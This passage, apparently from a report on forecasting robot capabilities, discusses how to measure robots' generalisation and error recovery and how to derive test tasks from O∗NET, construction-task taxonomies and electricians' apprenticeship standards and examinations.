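The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, released a beta version of nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Two of them mainly concern robots. The manipulation indicator covers handling objects, and the robotic intelligence indicator covers working independently towards a goal. Both are general scales with five levels.

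| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple rigid objects in fixed, tidy places, such as cereal boxes in a warehouse | Repetitive work in fully known surroundings, such as robot vacuuming |
| 2 | Some clutter and varied positions, such as picking up toy blocks | Set tasks with small changes in layout, such as fruit picking |
| 3 | Moderate clutter and awkward materials, such as setting a table | Several flexible steps and unknown kinds of object, such as helping to assemble furniture |
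| 4 | Heavy clutter, hidden items and moving parts, such as unloading a dishwasher | Long jobs in changing conditions, such as cooking with the ingredients available |
| 5 | Any surroundings, with the skill and speed of a person, such as helping someone dress | Loosely defined jobs in unstructured places, such as assisting disabled people at home |

Levels on both scales rise largely with clutter, uncertainty and change. The movement needed to pick something up may be much the same at levels 2 and 4, but at level 4 the robot has to find the object behind other things and cope if it is not where it should be. Fitting the valve under a crowded sink would be roughly level 4 on both scales. If the householder said only that the cupboard smelled damp, the job would be closer to level 5 for robotic intelligence, because the robot would have to work out what needed doing.

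The OECD rated the best robots at about level 2 on both scales, describing systems that work well in controlled settings but struggle when objects or their locations vary a lot. The rating predates π0.7 and Helix 2.5, which do some things the scales place at level 3, such as handling unknown kinds of object. There is a reasonable case for raising robots to level 3 in manipulation, although a robot that fails 44% of the time at three household chores would be a weak example of that level.

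Forecasters should be cautious about using a single level, because each scale combines abilities that robots have to different degrees. The OECD's robotic intelligence scale puts high-performance driving in varied and changing surroundings at level 5, yet driverless taxis were already carrying passengers when the OECD rated robots at level 2. The scales also need better tests. The manipulation rating drew on 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels, but the OECD found no benchmarks that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively, so there is no standard way to prove that a robot has reached level 4.

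### When a robot has seen nearly everything

The more varied a model's training data, the harder it is to say what is new to the model. Physical Intelligence says it generally cannot quantify how unfamiliar its test instructions are to π0.7. In the air fryer test, the company's own robot recordings did not include the task, but similar appliances appeared in recordings of people and in data from other sources.

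Figure measured how much its test chores overlapped with its pretraining data. 爱范儿 reports that none of the chores made up more than 1.90% of that data. But a small share of a very large dataset can still be a lot of practice. According to 腾讯科技, Figure adds about 35 minutes of human recordings every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be nearly 1,000 hours. Evaluators therefore need the number of hours as well as the percentage.

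Testers can also give a robot an instruction that contradicts its training data. Physical Intelligence's robots had often practised clearing tables by putting rubbish in one bin and dishes in another, so the company asked π0.7 to do the reverse. Older models tended to keep sorting the familiar way, and π0.7 did much better. *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses the same reversal because only the rule changes, while the workspace, the objects and the form of the instruction stay the same. For the valve job, a tester could ask a robot that has always installed valves to take one out and cap the pipe.

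Developers can also remove some of the training data and measure how much worse the model performs. Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data, and another without a random 20%. Only the first got much worse at unfamiliar short tasks, which shows how much its success at "new" tasks depended on training on many others. A strict test for the valve would retrain the model without any plumbing recordings, but that would be expensive, and only the developer could do it.

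A less expensive test is to compare the robot with people who face the same unfamiliar conditions. Physical Intelligence asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with a type of robot arm they had never used for folding. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7, which also had no folding data for that arm, succeeded in 80%. The robot's score is more impressive because skilled people did only about as well. For the valve task, the natural comparison would be a competent plumber who has never seen the house.

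*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends comparing models in pairs on tasks suggested by the public, because this makes it harder for developers to tune a model to a known list. This works only if the volunteers are reliable, as the unfinished judging in RoboArena showed.

A test house is no longer new once recordings made in it are used for training. Physical Intelligence trains its models on recordings of earlier models at work, including recordings made during tests, so it had to exclude the generalisation tests from π0.7's training data. An outside tester cannot easily check that a company has done this, so a fair test of each new model would require a different set of kitchens.

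## How is error recovery measured, and why does it decide long jobs?

Fitting a shut-off valve under a kitchen sink can easily take 50 steps, counting each grip, turn, measurement and change of tool. A robot that gets 98% of steps right but cannot correct mistakes finishes only when all 50 steps go right. The chance of that is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. Plumbers also drop nuts and misjudge grips, but they notice and try again.

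### The arithmetic of a long job

Let p be the chance that a step goes right first time, r the share of errors that the robot catches and corrects, and n the number of steps. The chance of finishing the job is

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If p is 98% and r is 90%, only one step in 500 ends in an uncorrected error, and the robot finishes a 50-step job about 90% of the time. A robot that could not recover from errors would have to make a tenth as many to do as well. The table shows the chance of finishing jobs of different lengths when p stays at 98%.

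| Steps in the job | No errors corrected | Half corrected | 90% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 67% |

To recover from an error, a robot has to notice it and fix it. If it notices a share d of its errors and fixes a share f of those, it corrects a share r = d × f of all its errors. If d and f are both 90%, the robot corrects only 81% of its errors and finishes the 50-step job 83% of the time. To correct 90% of its errors, d and f both have to be about 95%.

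Robots fail at both noticing errors and fixing them. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 manipulation benchmarks, with no training on the tasks, and stated the aim of every movement. The same model, acting as a critic, then judged whether each movement had achieved its aim. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, Astra did not notice that the gripper was already empty and went on with the lift or carry. When it brought a part to the right place but narrowly missed the fit, it recovered only about one time in three, and extra attempts did not solve the problem. The difficulty there was probably in fixing the error, since the tightest fits needed millimetre accuracy from camera images alone.

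Noticing a fault also depends on knowing what should have happened. When Du and colleagues hid the stated aims from the critic, its agreement with human labels on 400 movements fell from 79% to 25%, because the same motion can be an unfinished reach or a missed grasp. Even with the aims, the critic scored only 13 points above the 66% it would have reached by calling every movement a failure, since two-thirds of them were failures. Agreement rose above 90% after the human annotators rechecked the disputed cases, but by then they had seen the model's answers.

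The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a corrected error doesn't make later steps harder. It also ignores false alarms, such as when a robot wrongly concludes that a joint leaks and takes apart good work. Its percentages are therefore rough and probably too optimistic.

### Errors that cannot be undone

A robot that drops a screw loses a minute. If a failed attempt leaves everything as it was, even a clumsy robot can recover by trying again, because a 50% chance of success on each try becomes a 94% chance over four tries. Recovering from this kind of error requires little planning beyond checking each step and allowing some spare time.

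A plumber can sometimes fix a pipe cut too short with a coupling and a spare length of pipe, but drilling through a live cable may cause an injury that can't be undone. For such steps f is close to zero, so the robot has to prevent the error. It can measure twice, cut the pipe long and trim it, run a cable detector over the wall, or switch off the supply. Catching a wrong mark before the cut has the same effect in the formula as correcting the error afterwards.

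Suppose that three of the 50 steps cannot be undone and the robot does not check before taking them, but still corrects 90% of its errors on the other 47. It then finishes the job 86% of the time instead of 90%, and those three steps cause about two-fifths of its failures. General AI models may help with such checks. Anthropic reports that newer models are better at recognising when a robot model's proposed action will fail, and less likely to defer to that model indiscriminately.

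The same distinction helps explain which robots people already pay for. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off without harm, whereas a robot that is cooking can't recover from errors because of the timing. Delivery robots already serve paying customers, but robot cooks are still in early research.

### Four measures and their weaknesses

The success rate is the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result. It depends heavily on the time limit. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Physical Intelligence tested robots on assembling cardboard boxes, most failures came from exceeding the 600-second limit. A longer limit would have raised the success rate without any change to the robot. The success rate also counts an attempt with five corrected fumbles the same as a clean one.

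Measuring interventions per hour of working time makes slow robots look better. A robot that needs help once per valve averages one intervention per hour if each valve takes an hour, but only 0.1 if each takes ten hours. Counting interventions per finished job avoids this problem, but it still treats a twenty-second nudge the same as a long rescue.

Time between failures is the working time divided by the number of failures, and it can vary greatly with the size of the fleet and the meaning of "failure". *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that trained together and had a fault somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about one fault per robot every 35 hours. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. They were breakdowns of the equipment and its software, and the team counted failed attempts at the task separately.

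For the fourth measure, a tester disturbs the work, perhaps by pulling a nut out of the gripper, and records how often the robot still finishes. Every robot can face the same disturbance, which makes comparison fair. But testers tend to choose disturbances that are easy to stage and see, and a team that knows the list can train for it. Measuring the share of its own errors that a robot fixes avoids these problems but rewards clumsiness. A robot that drops ten nuts and picks up all ten scores 100%, while a careful robot whose only error is one it cannot fix scores zero.

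### A day of folding napkins

DYNA's 24-hour run in 2025 tested endurance on a short, repeated job. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, describes a pair of arms that took a napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reports that the company's earlier models usually lost stability after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. The new model first managed eight hours alone, then 24 hours at low output, and finally 24 hours at 60% of human speed. DYNA credits a reward model, a program that scores how well the work is going and so helps the robot detect errors and recover. One common error is pulling several napkins from the stack at once.

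The run produced more than 850 napkins, although SiliconANGLE (2025) and other early reports put the figure at more than 700. A success rate of 99.4% means about five bad napkins, and each failure spoiled only one napkin. If a single bad napkin had ended the run, the chance of reaching 850 would have been about 0.6%. The run was 850 separate jobs of about six steps, with each step succeeding about 99.9% of the time after any corrections. A robot with the same success rate per step would finish the valve job 95% of the time, but the napkin robot repeats the same six steps, while the valve job has hardly any repeated steps.

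One day without help also leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a robot needs it. A robot that needs help every eight hours on average would get through 24 hours alone about one time in 20, and a company can choose which run to publish.

The commercial work is better evidence of reliability. In the laundry deployment, 99% of more than 200,000 towels passed the quality check, so about 2,000 failed. The Robot Report says DYNA's robots were running 16 hours a day in hotels, restaurants, laundromats and gyms. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they began rolling out at the dumpling chain Din Tai Fung in August 2026, after folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day, almost double the 2025 figure. The towel and hour totals do not show how often staff had to step in, and they come from handling flat cloth, where almost every error has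 minor consequences.

### Training on corrections and experience

A robot trained only on clean demonstrations sees few examples of tasks going wrong, so one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. The usual remedy, called DAgger, is to let the robot work, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training data.

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 model learned from corrections and from its own attempts. Amin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of one job. Robots then attempted the job while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over to correct a mistake. A second model learned from these records to predict how many steps remained before success. The team labelled an action good if it improved this prediction by more than a set amount or was part of an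 expert's correction, and bad otherwise. They trained the robot model on all the actions with their labels, then prompted it to produce only good actions.

The finished robots succeeded more than 90% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and assembling boxes, but not at folding a wider range of clothes. On espresso and the wider range of clothes, they failed about half as often as robots trained only on demonstrations and completed more than twice as many successful jobs per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. When one starting position often led the robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar face down, two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections brought its success rate to 97%, though people still had to mark every attempt and reset the scene.

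*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a 96-robot system that relied even less on experts. After each failure, software searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments resembling the run-up to the failure, and the robots' shared model trained more on those moments. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with no new corrections, in 120 trials on robots that had not collected the training data.

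Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, trained recovery as a separate skill. One model does the task and another restores the scene. A general AI model monitors the camera feeds, decides when recovery is needed, chooses a named recovery such as "push the stuck ring down", and checks the result before the task resumes. If no recovery works, a person demonstrates a new one for the robot to learn. Many of the first recoveries came from a simulated copy of the workstation, where failures cause no damage.

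Across four real tasks, with 20 trials each, training on corrections and successful attempts raised average success from 24% to 78%, and the recovery model raised it to 88%. The recovery model's biggest gain on any task was 15 points, which is only three trials. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth, though a robot that needed help a third of the time would still complete seven attempts without help about one time in 17. In a later 14-minute session on four workstations, people controlled the robots for 11% of the time.

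### Benchmarks of recovery

Most robot benchmarks start every attempt from a tidy scene, but *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from robots' mistakes. The team ran six robot models on 130 simulated tasks and let them fail without interference. They saved 2,178 of the resulting scenes as starting points and sorted them into four levels. For each level, the table gives a version for the valve and the best score any of six tested models achieved on the largest group of tasks.

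| Level | What the robot must do | Example with the valve | Best recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action | Grip the nut again after missing it | 39% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to a small change | Pick up the nut from where it rolled | 21% |
| 3 | Put the object right before going on | Straighten a ring that has jammed at an angle | 18% |
| 4 | Clear a problem outside the task itself | Move a bottle that has fallen across the pipe | 0% |

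Every model lost more than half its success rate on these scenes, including some that score close to 100% on the ordinary version of the test. Retraining two models on 3,184 recovery demonstrations helped only a little. They improved from 13% to 21% and from 19% to 24% on one group of tasks, with smaller gains or almost none on most of the others. The models also recovered more often when they made fewer movements between looks at the scene. With more movements between looks, the robot takes longer to notice that something has gone wrong.

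The benchmark's recovery consistency measure can mislead. It is one minus the spread of a model's recovery rates across tasks, so a model that never recovers scores a perfect 1. The two models with the highest consistency were generally among the weakest at recovering. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models are steadier because they learn to predict the effects of actions, but low recovery rates on every task would also produce high consistency.

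### Does recovery show general capability?

The argument that it does starts from the fact that a job can go wrong in more ways than anyone could rehearse. To deal with an unrehearsed error, a robot has to compare the scene with what should have happened and work out how to recover. The scores of zero at level 4 fit this view, since those models had practiced the tasks extensively. So do the results for GPT-6 Astra, which had no practice but recovered from 58% of its failed movements. Half of its successful attempts included at least one corrected failure. The two studies used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

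On a narrow job, though, the common errors may be few enough for a robot to learn one by one. DYNA's robot can handle a clump of napkins because clumps occur throughout the day. Liu, Cheng and colleagues needed only six or seven simulated recovery skills for each task. Poor recovery is also ambiguous, because Astra's trouble with tight fits may come from limits on what it can see and how finely it can move, however well it understands the fault.

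Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different errors. Robots can be trained to recover from familiar errors, so narrow robots will often pass a test of that skill. An error outside the robot's training is much more informative, especially if repeating the last step won't help. Suppose the robot turns off the water to the house and opens the tap to drain the pipe, but the water keeps dribbling because the old stopcock no longer closes fully. Training on dropped nuts won't help here. The robot has to realise that the pipe should be dry by now, hold off sawing and look for another way to stop the water. Asking the householder where the street valve is would be sensible, although it would count against the robot in a tally of interventions.

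## How can candidate tasks be drawn from occupational task lists?

A forecaster who invents robot tasks one at a time, such as dealing with a stopcock that no longer closes, can easily choose those that suit an argument, even if each is a good test. Narayanan similarly objected to Moravec's paradox on the grounds that researchers discuss only the tasks they find interesting. Official lists of occupational tasks reduce this bias because their compilers had other purposes, such as advising job seekers. The lists also include dull tasks that forecasters would be unlikely to think of.

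### What O∗NET contains

The most detailed list is O∗NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the United States Department of Labor maintains for more than 900 occupations. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes how O∗NET is organized. Each occupation has its own task statements, about 19,000 across all occupations. These are linked to about 2,000 detailed work activities that occupations share, which are grouped into 332 broader activities and then into 41 general ones, such as handling and moving objects. A forecaster can therefore take an electrician's task, find the detailed activity it is linked to, and look under that activity for a similar task in another trade.

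For the ratings, people who do the job report whether each task is part of their work, how important it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often they do it. The public website converts importance to a scale from 0 to 100. O∗NET OnLine's *Electricians* lists 21 tasks, 20 of them "core" and one "supplemental". The supplemental task, helping in emergencies with floodlights or generators, has an importance of 71, higher than four of the core tasks. It is probably supplemental because too few electricians do it.

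Importance ratings can change even when the work does not. The Voorhees Center's *Electricians*, which uses data from 2022, lists testing circuits as a daily task with an importance of 89. The current importance rating is 78. Testing still matters as much to the job, so the rating probably fell because different people answered the survey.

O∗NET also rates the level of each ability that an occupation requires, from 0 to 7, with everyday examples as anchors. For finger dexterity, putting coins in a parking meter is near the bottom and assembling the inside of a wristwatch is near the top. The anchors are ordered by how hard people find them, so they may be a poor guide to the order of robot milestones. A factory robot with fixed parts might assemble the watch before a household robot could find the slot on an unfamiliar meter. The levels also describe a whole occupation, so they do not show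 which of an electrician's tasks need the most finger dexterity. In *Electricians*, a 2024 copy of the ability scores, close-up vision and "problem sensitivity" tie for the highest score. Problem sensitivity means noticing that something is wrong, without necessarily solving it, which is one part of error recovery.

The work-context questions cover working conditions. Among electricians, 96% use their hands continually or almost continually, 76% call exactness extremely important and 73% face hazardous conditions every day. Other questions cover cramped spaces, ladders and bad lighting, all of which a test could reproduce. Workers also report how automated their job is, and 93% of electricians answered "not at all". That share would be a lagging indicator of robot ability, since it will change only after robots are working on ordinary sites.

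The International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) sorts all jobs into 436 groups, each with a short description of typical tasks, so that countries can compare their statistics. The European Commission's European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations (ESCO) divides those groups into about 3,000 occupations and lists the essential and optional skills for each. ESCO has no workers' ratings of importance or frequency, so it is less useful for choosing tasks. It can still help a forecaster check that a task from American data belongs to the same trade in Europe, and O∗NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* page links the American and European lists.

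### What AI studies do with physical tasks

Researchers already use O∗NET heavily to estimate which jobs AI will affect. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O∗NET System*, found that 16 of the 19 core studies they reviewed used O∗NET. But most recent studies are about chatbots and similar software, so they remove the physical tasks or score them as zero.

Tomlinson and colleagues needed to know which tasks Microsoft's Copilot could not do because it has no body, so they had GPT-5 label 18,796 task statements by whether the work requires touching or moving objects or people, not counting keyboard or mouse use. Two people also labelled a random sample of 200. One agreed with the model on 183 and the other on 184, and they agreed with each other on 181. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 and 0.84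 between the model and each person, and 0.80 between the two people. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human annotator, but at these rates each person would probably dispute 1,500 or more of the 18,796 labels. The definition is also broad, since handing someone a receipt would count as physical.

When Tomlinson and colleagues estimated how much of a job Copilot could do itself, tasks labeled as physical added nothing to the score but still counted in the total, so mainly manual occupations scored low.

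Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored tasks by how easily developers could train AI on them through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. They gave zero to any task that needs substantial physical work, which was 43.9% of the tasks, or about 7,900. Construction had the lowest average of any occupational group, 7.6 out of 100, and 47 occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, scored zero on every task. Three AI models agreed on whether a task was physical in 94% to 95% of cases.

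Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink explicitly leave robotics out of this index, so a zero does not mean that robots cannot do the task. They also argue that nobody can build a training environment for work that has no digital form, although roboticists already train and test robots in simulated kitchens. For a forecaster, the index is mainly useful for its rejected tasks, which supply about 7,900 candidate milestones. It doesn't help rank them, because loading a dishwasher and carving stone both score zero.

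In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 physical and non-physical tasks on features that Moravec's paradox suggests are important, including how much of the skill is hard to put into words and how much data exists. Maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed to automation. The ranking may be correct, but it cannot be evidence for Moravec's paradox, because the scoring assumes it.

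In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) studied where people use AI now. None of the 13,275 AI applications they classified acted on physical objects, because their source listed only software. They then added 20.8 million robots and estimated that physical activities account for 12% of the market value of all AI systems. They also split O∗NET's task statements into 15,989 simpler activities, because many statements combine several activities in one sentence.

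### From task statements to robot actions

*A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (Sakib, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers the physical work that most of these studies set aside, though only in construction. Its list of actions, TARCAT, starts from the seven construction occupations that employ the most Americans, excluding heavy-machinery operators: labourers, carpenters, electricians, plumbers, painters, bricklayers and roofers. O∗NET has 169 task statements for these occupations, and the team classed 137 as involving physical movement.

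The team then had ChatGPT search YouTube for instructional videos of the physical tasks and kept 30 that showed the work clearly. These videos covered 59 of the physical tasks, and the other 78 have no breakdown. The team broke down the 32 non-physical tasks from their wording alone, which brought the total to 91. Coverage was 54% overall but only 43% for physical tasks.

An annotator labelled each segment of the videos with the basic action it showed, which produced a vocabulary of 41 actions. Twelve are mental or social, such as taking measurements or signalling to a crane driver, and 29 are physical, such as cutting, pouring or climbing. Each action has blanks to fill in, so "take measurements" becomes "read the pressure gauge" once someone names the gauge. Several actions together make a skill. To fasten something with a power tool, for example, a robot positions the screw, positions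 the tool, presses the trigger and pushes.

Of the 643 labels, 278 were for moving and positioning things with the arm. The next largest group, with 114, was problem solving, such as working out where to drill or checking a ladder's locks. Manual trades therefore involve a good deal of looking and deciding, which appears even in videos made to show the handwork. But instructional videos usually show a competent person doing a job that goes to plan, so they contain little information about problems such as dropped nuts and stuck screws.

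Sakib and colleagues also had a robot arm with a many-jointed hand perform four of the activities: positioning a power screwdriver, putting a hammer in a box, hammering a nail and brushing objects aside. This shows that an engineer can turn some of the labels into robot movements. It is weak evidence of what robots can do on a building site, because the team scripted the movements in advance and reported no success rates or numbers of attempts. The four activities came from only three of the seven groups of physical actions, and none came from the finger-manipulation group, which matters most for wiring.

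### The OECD's capability gap

In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD argues against starting from tasks because there are too many to follow and most need several abilities, which AI may acquire at different times. It prefers its nine capability scales, two of which are for robots.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) connects those scales to about 900 occupations. It compares the level a job requires on each scale with the level AI has reached, and combines the shortfalls into an "AI Capability Gap index". For example, if a job needed level 4 in manipulation and the best robots were at level 2, the shortfall would be two levels. A low index means current AI is close to meeting the job's requirements.

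Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports total capability shortfalls of 0.8 for office work, 2.0 for factory production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 6.4 for community and social service. Kitchen work therefore appears much closer to automation than social work, although Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted a whole recipe. Its total is probably low because kitchen work makes modest demands on language and social skills, so most of its nine shortfalls are small. But a robot that cannot handle food cannot cook, even if it meets every other requirement. Forecasters choosing physical milestones should therefore ignore the total and look at the shortfalls in manipulation and robotic intelligence.

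The OECD measure describes whole occupations, so it cannot yet show which of an electrician's tasks robots are closest to being able to do. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists a task-level version among possible future work. The OECD had already outlined a method in *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*. Experts on each job would judge the capability levels required for a sample of tasks, and AI tools would extend those judgements to the rest of O∗NET and ESCO.

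### One electrician's task, step by step

One of O∗NET's core tasks for electricians is "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components." Its importance score is 83, or about 4.3 on a five-point scale, which ranks it joint sixth of the 21. It ties with keeping one's licence up to date, so the score does not measure difficulty. Tomlinson and colleagues weight each task by 2 to the power of its five-point importance, multiplied by the share of workers who do it. Fastening boxes to walls scores 68, or about 3.7, so if equal shares of electricians do both tasks, connecting wires would count about one and a half times as much.

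The statement is too loose to be a milestone, because a robot could meet it by pushing a wire into a spring clip on a workbench, which counts as an "other component". A narrower version is to add a breaker to a house's electrical panel and connect one new circuit to it. The table breaks this job into TARCAT actions, covering only the live wire and leaving out the walk to the panel.

| Step | TARCAT action | What the action leaves open |
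|---|---|---|
| Read the panel's label and the breaker's rating | Study plan, instruction or specifications | Whether the breaker suits this panel and this thickness of wire |
| Turn off the main switch | Pull or push an object with fingers | Which parts stay live afterwards |
| Check for voltage | Take measurements | Where to touch, and whether the tester works |
| Unscrew the cover | Twist an object using wrist rotation | What to do about a painted-over screw |
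| Lift the cover away | Grab an object | How to keep it from slipping onto live parts |
| Push the breaker into its slot | Pull or push an object with arm | How to tell that it is fully in |
| Cut the wire and strip its end | Cut an object | How much copper to bare, and how to avoid nicking it |
| Put the bare end into the terminal | Position an object | How far in it must go |
| Tighten the terminal screw | Twist an object using wrist rotation | How tight |
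| Restore the power and check the circuit | Inspect to check state or find issues | What to do if the breaker trips |

The job uses nine of the 41 actions, and the hard parts are mostly in the right-hand column. In a typical American panel, the cables feeding the main switch stay live even when the switch is off, so someone who stopped at the second row could be killed. "Position an object" covers both lining up a strip of roof flashing and getting a bare wire into a small hole. The scripted arm that positioned a screwdriver has performed this action, but that is little reason to expect it could wire a breaker.

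Task statements also differ in size. Stripping the end of a wire is part of one row here, but Stevens College's *Electrical Construction and Maintenance Essential Skills* lists stripping the end of a wire and attaching it to a terminal as a task for electricians' helpers. The electricians' list includes "use a variety of tools", which has no result that a judge could check. O∗NET defines a task as roughly the smallest piece of work with a meaningful outcome, but its writers have not always followed this definition.

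Before the breaker job could be a test, it would need conditions, tolerances and a pass mark. The conditions would cover how old and crowded the panel is, what tools and lighting the robot gets, and how much help and practice it may have. The tolerances would cover the length of bare copper, the tightness of the screw, which manufacturers specify, and the damage allowed to the wire. The pass mark would set how many panels the robot must complete, in what time, and which mistakes mean immediate failure. Trade examiners have to settle most of these points for human trainees. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two OECD pilot studies that used 13 tasks from licensing and certification tests in six occupations.

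### Which tasks to pick

Sampling by employment, as Sakib and colleagues did, selects tasks that matter to many workers. But it favours large trades over small ones such as lift repair, which may be just as informative about robots. It also favours work that has so far been hard or uneconomic to automate, because few workers remain in the kinds of work that machines took over long ago.

Employment figures also don't show differences within a trade. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises most indices of AI's effect on jobs for relying on American data and assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same set of tasks. An electrician who wires new offices and one who repairs old houses have the same O∗NET record, but the repair work is probably a much better test of how well a robot handles unexpected conditions.

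Sampling tasks by their importance ratings would bring in a lot of paperwork and planning. About a third of the electrician's 21 statements concern plans, estimates, training, advice or business records, and one of the two highest-rated, at 91, is about sketches and blueprints. Removing the non-physical tasks first would solve that, but workers probably rate a task as important because mistakes have serious consequences or because they do it often, and neither makes it a good test of generality. Fastening boxes to walls ranks near the bottom, yet it requires a robot to find a stud behind plaster in a room it has never seen.

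The third option is to choose a few tasks that together use as many different actions as possible. Adding a roofing job to the breaker job would bring in climbing, carrying heavy loads and swinging a hammer. This is the best basis for a warning of general capability, because a narrow system is less likely to manage very different tasks. But the selection depends on how the taxonomy divides actions. TARCAT separates pouring from scooping but has a single action for positioning, so a sample chosen for variety would probably include mixing mortar and might contain only one task that needs accurate placement, at which robots often fail.

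O∗NET's links between occupations can help test whether a robot's skills transfer from one job to another. For a broad electrician's task about assembling, installing and testing equipment, O∗NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List* gives ten closely related tasks among electricians' helpers, five among lift installers and four among aircraft electronics technicians. A tester could take a robot that had practised only the electrician's task and try it on the aircraft version. Only O∗NET's descriptions of the tasks are known to be similar, so someone who knows both trades would need to check that the work is similar too.

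Whichever basis the forecaster chooses, drawing the final tasks at random from a published pool would prevent hand-picking. The pool also needs to be large, because a company could train on every task in a small one. At ten hours of recordings per task, it could cover all 137 of TARCAT's physical tasks with 1,370 hours, a small fraction of the 100,000 hours that Xiaomi collected. Covering the roughly 7,900 physical tasks in the reinforcement-learning index would take nearly 80,000 hours. The largest companies could collect that much too, but a robot that had learned all 7,900 tasks would be hard to describe as narrow.

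## What do apprenticeship standards and trade examinations add?

O∗NET lists connecting wires to circuit breakers as a task but doesn't define what counts as doing it properly. The people who certify electricians have to define this because they must turn some candidates away. They write a competency standard that describes what a qualified person does, under what conditions and how well, and they decide who will judge. A forecaster can take from that standard many of the details missing from the O∗NET description.

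### What a standard specifies

The Red Seal is Canada's national certificate for skilled trades. *Red Seal Occupational Standard Construction Electrician* (2021) divides the electrician's trade into five areas and 28 tasks, each with several sub-tasks. The sub-task "installs wiring devices" covers wall sockets, switches, timers and relays. It lists 11 things the electrician does, from choosing the device to updating the paperwork, and pairs each one with evidence that the work meets the standard expected of a fully qualified worker. The table shows how useful this is for testing a robot on a socket.

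| Element | What the Canadian standard contains for a socket | What a robot test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A list of settings, including wet, outdoor, underground and hazardous places | The age and state of the wiring, and how much the robot may know beforehand |
| Performance criteria | No damage to the insulation and no strain on the wires or terminals | A way to inspect wires once they are back inside the wall |
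| Tolerances | Whatever the drawings, the manufacturer and the Canadian Electrical Code require | The actual figures, such as how tightly to turn each screw |
| Safety rules | A separate sub-task on locking off the supply so that nobody can turn it back on | A list of acts that end the attempt |
| Judge | None | An independent inspector |

The standard refers to the electrical code for socket measurements instead of giving its own. This means it doesn't need rewriting whenever the code changes, but a tester would have to pick an edition and copy out the figures.

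A neighbouring sub-task, on repairing the circuits that feed sockets and lights, is closer to the work in an old house. The electrician has to find the fault by inspection and with test instruments, remove the defective part without damaging anything else, fit an equivalent and test the circuit again. The standard divides this sub-task into six steps, so it would show that a robot that can only replace a part someone has already identified fails at the second.

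Skills England's *Installation and maintenance electrician* standard lists 15 duties, 19 items of knowledge, 15 skills and 8 behaviours. It expects electricians to work with minimal supervision, but also to know "when and from whom to seek help when needed". A tally of interventions would count such a request against a robot, even though asking for help is part of an electrician's job. A tester could instead count only the help that a competent electrician would not have needed.

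### One trade in four countries

England has the most demanding hands-on test of the four countries. The Institute for Apprenticeships' *Installation and maintenance electrician* sets out version 1.1 of the final assessment, which a later version has replaced. Apprentices typically trained for 48 months first. They then spent 17 hours in a test centre, spread over up to three working days:

- one hour on planning, risk assessment and making the supply safe
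- ten and a half hours on installing circuits, including lighting, a three-phase motor and supplies for equipment such as a vehicle charger
- three and a half hours on testing the installation
- two hours on finding faults in circuits that simulate real ones

An independent assessor watched up to four apprentices at a time. Apprentices who ran out of time on installation, testing or fault finding failed that part. If an apprentice did something unsafe while testing or fault finding, the assessor stopped the assessment and recorded a fail. Apprentices also had a 90-minute interview with at least 12 questions about workplace scenarios, and took a 40-question multiple-choice test during which they could consult the wiring regulations.

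The assessment took place in a centre because real sites may not offer every apprentice the right work at the right time, or in a standard form. This is fair to apprentices, but it removes most of the variation in working conditions that makes the trade a useful test for robots. A new test bay has no painted-over screws or wires cut too short unless an examiner adds them. The plan also names the kinds of circuit in advance, so a robotics company could build its own bay and practise in it for months. The two hours of fault finding would be the hardest part to rehearse if the examiners kept changing the faults.

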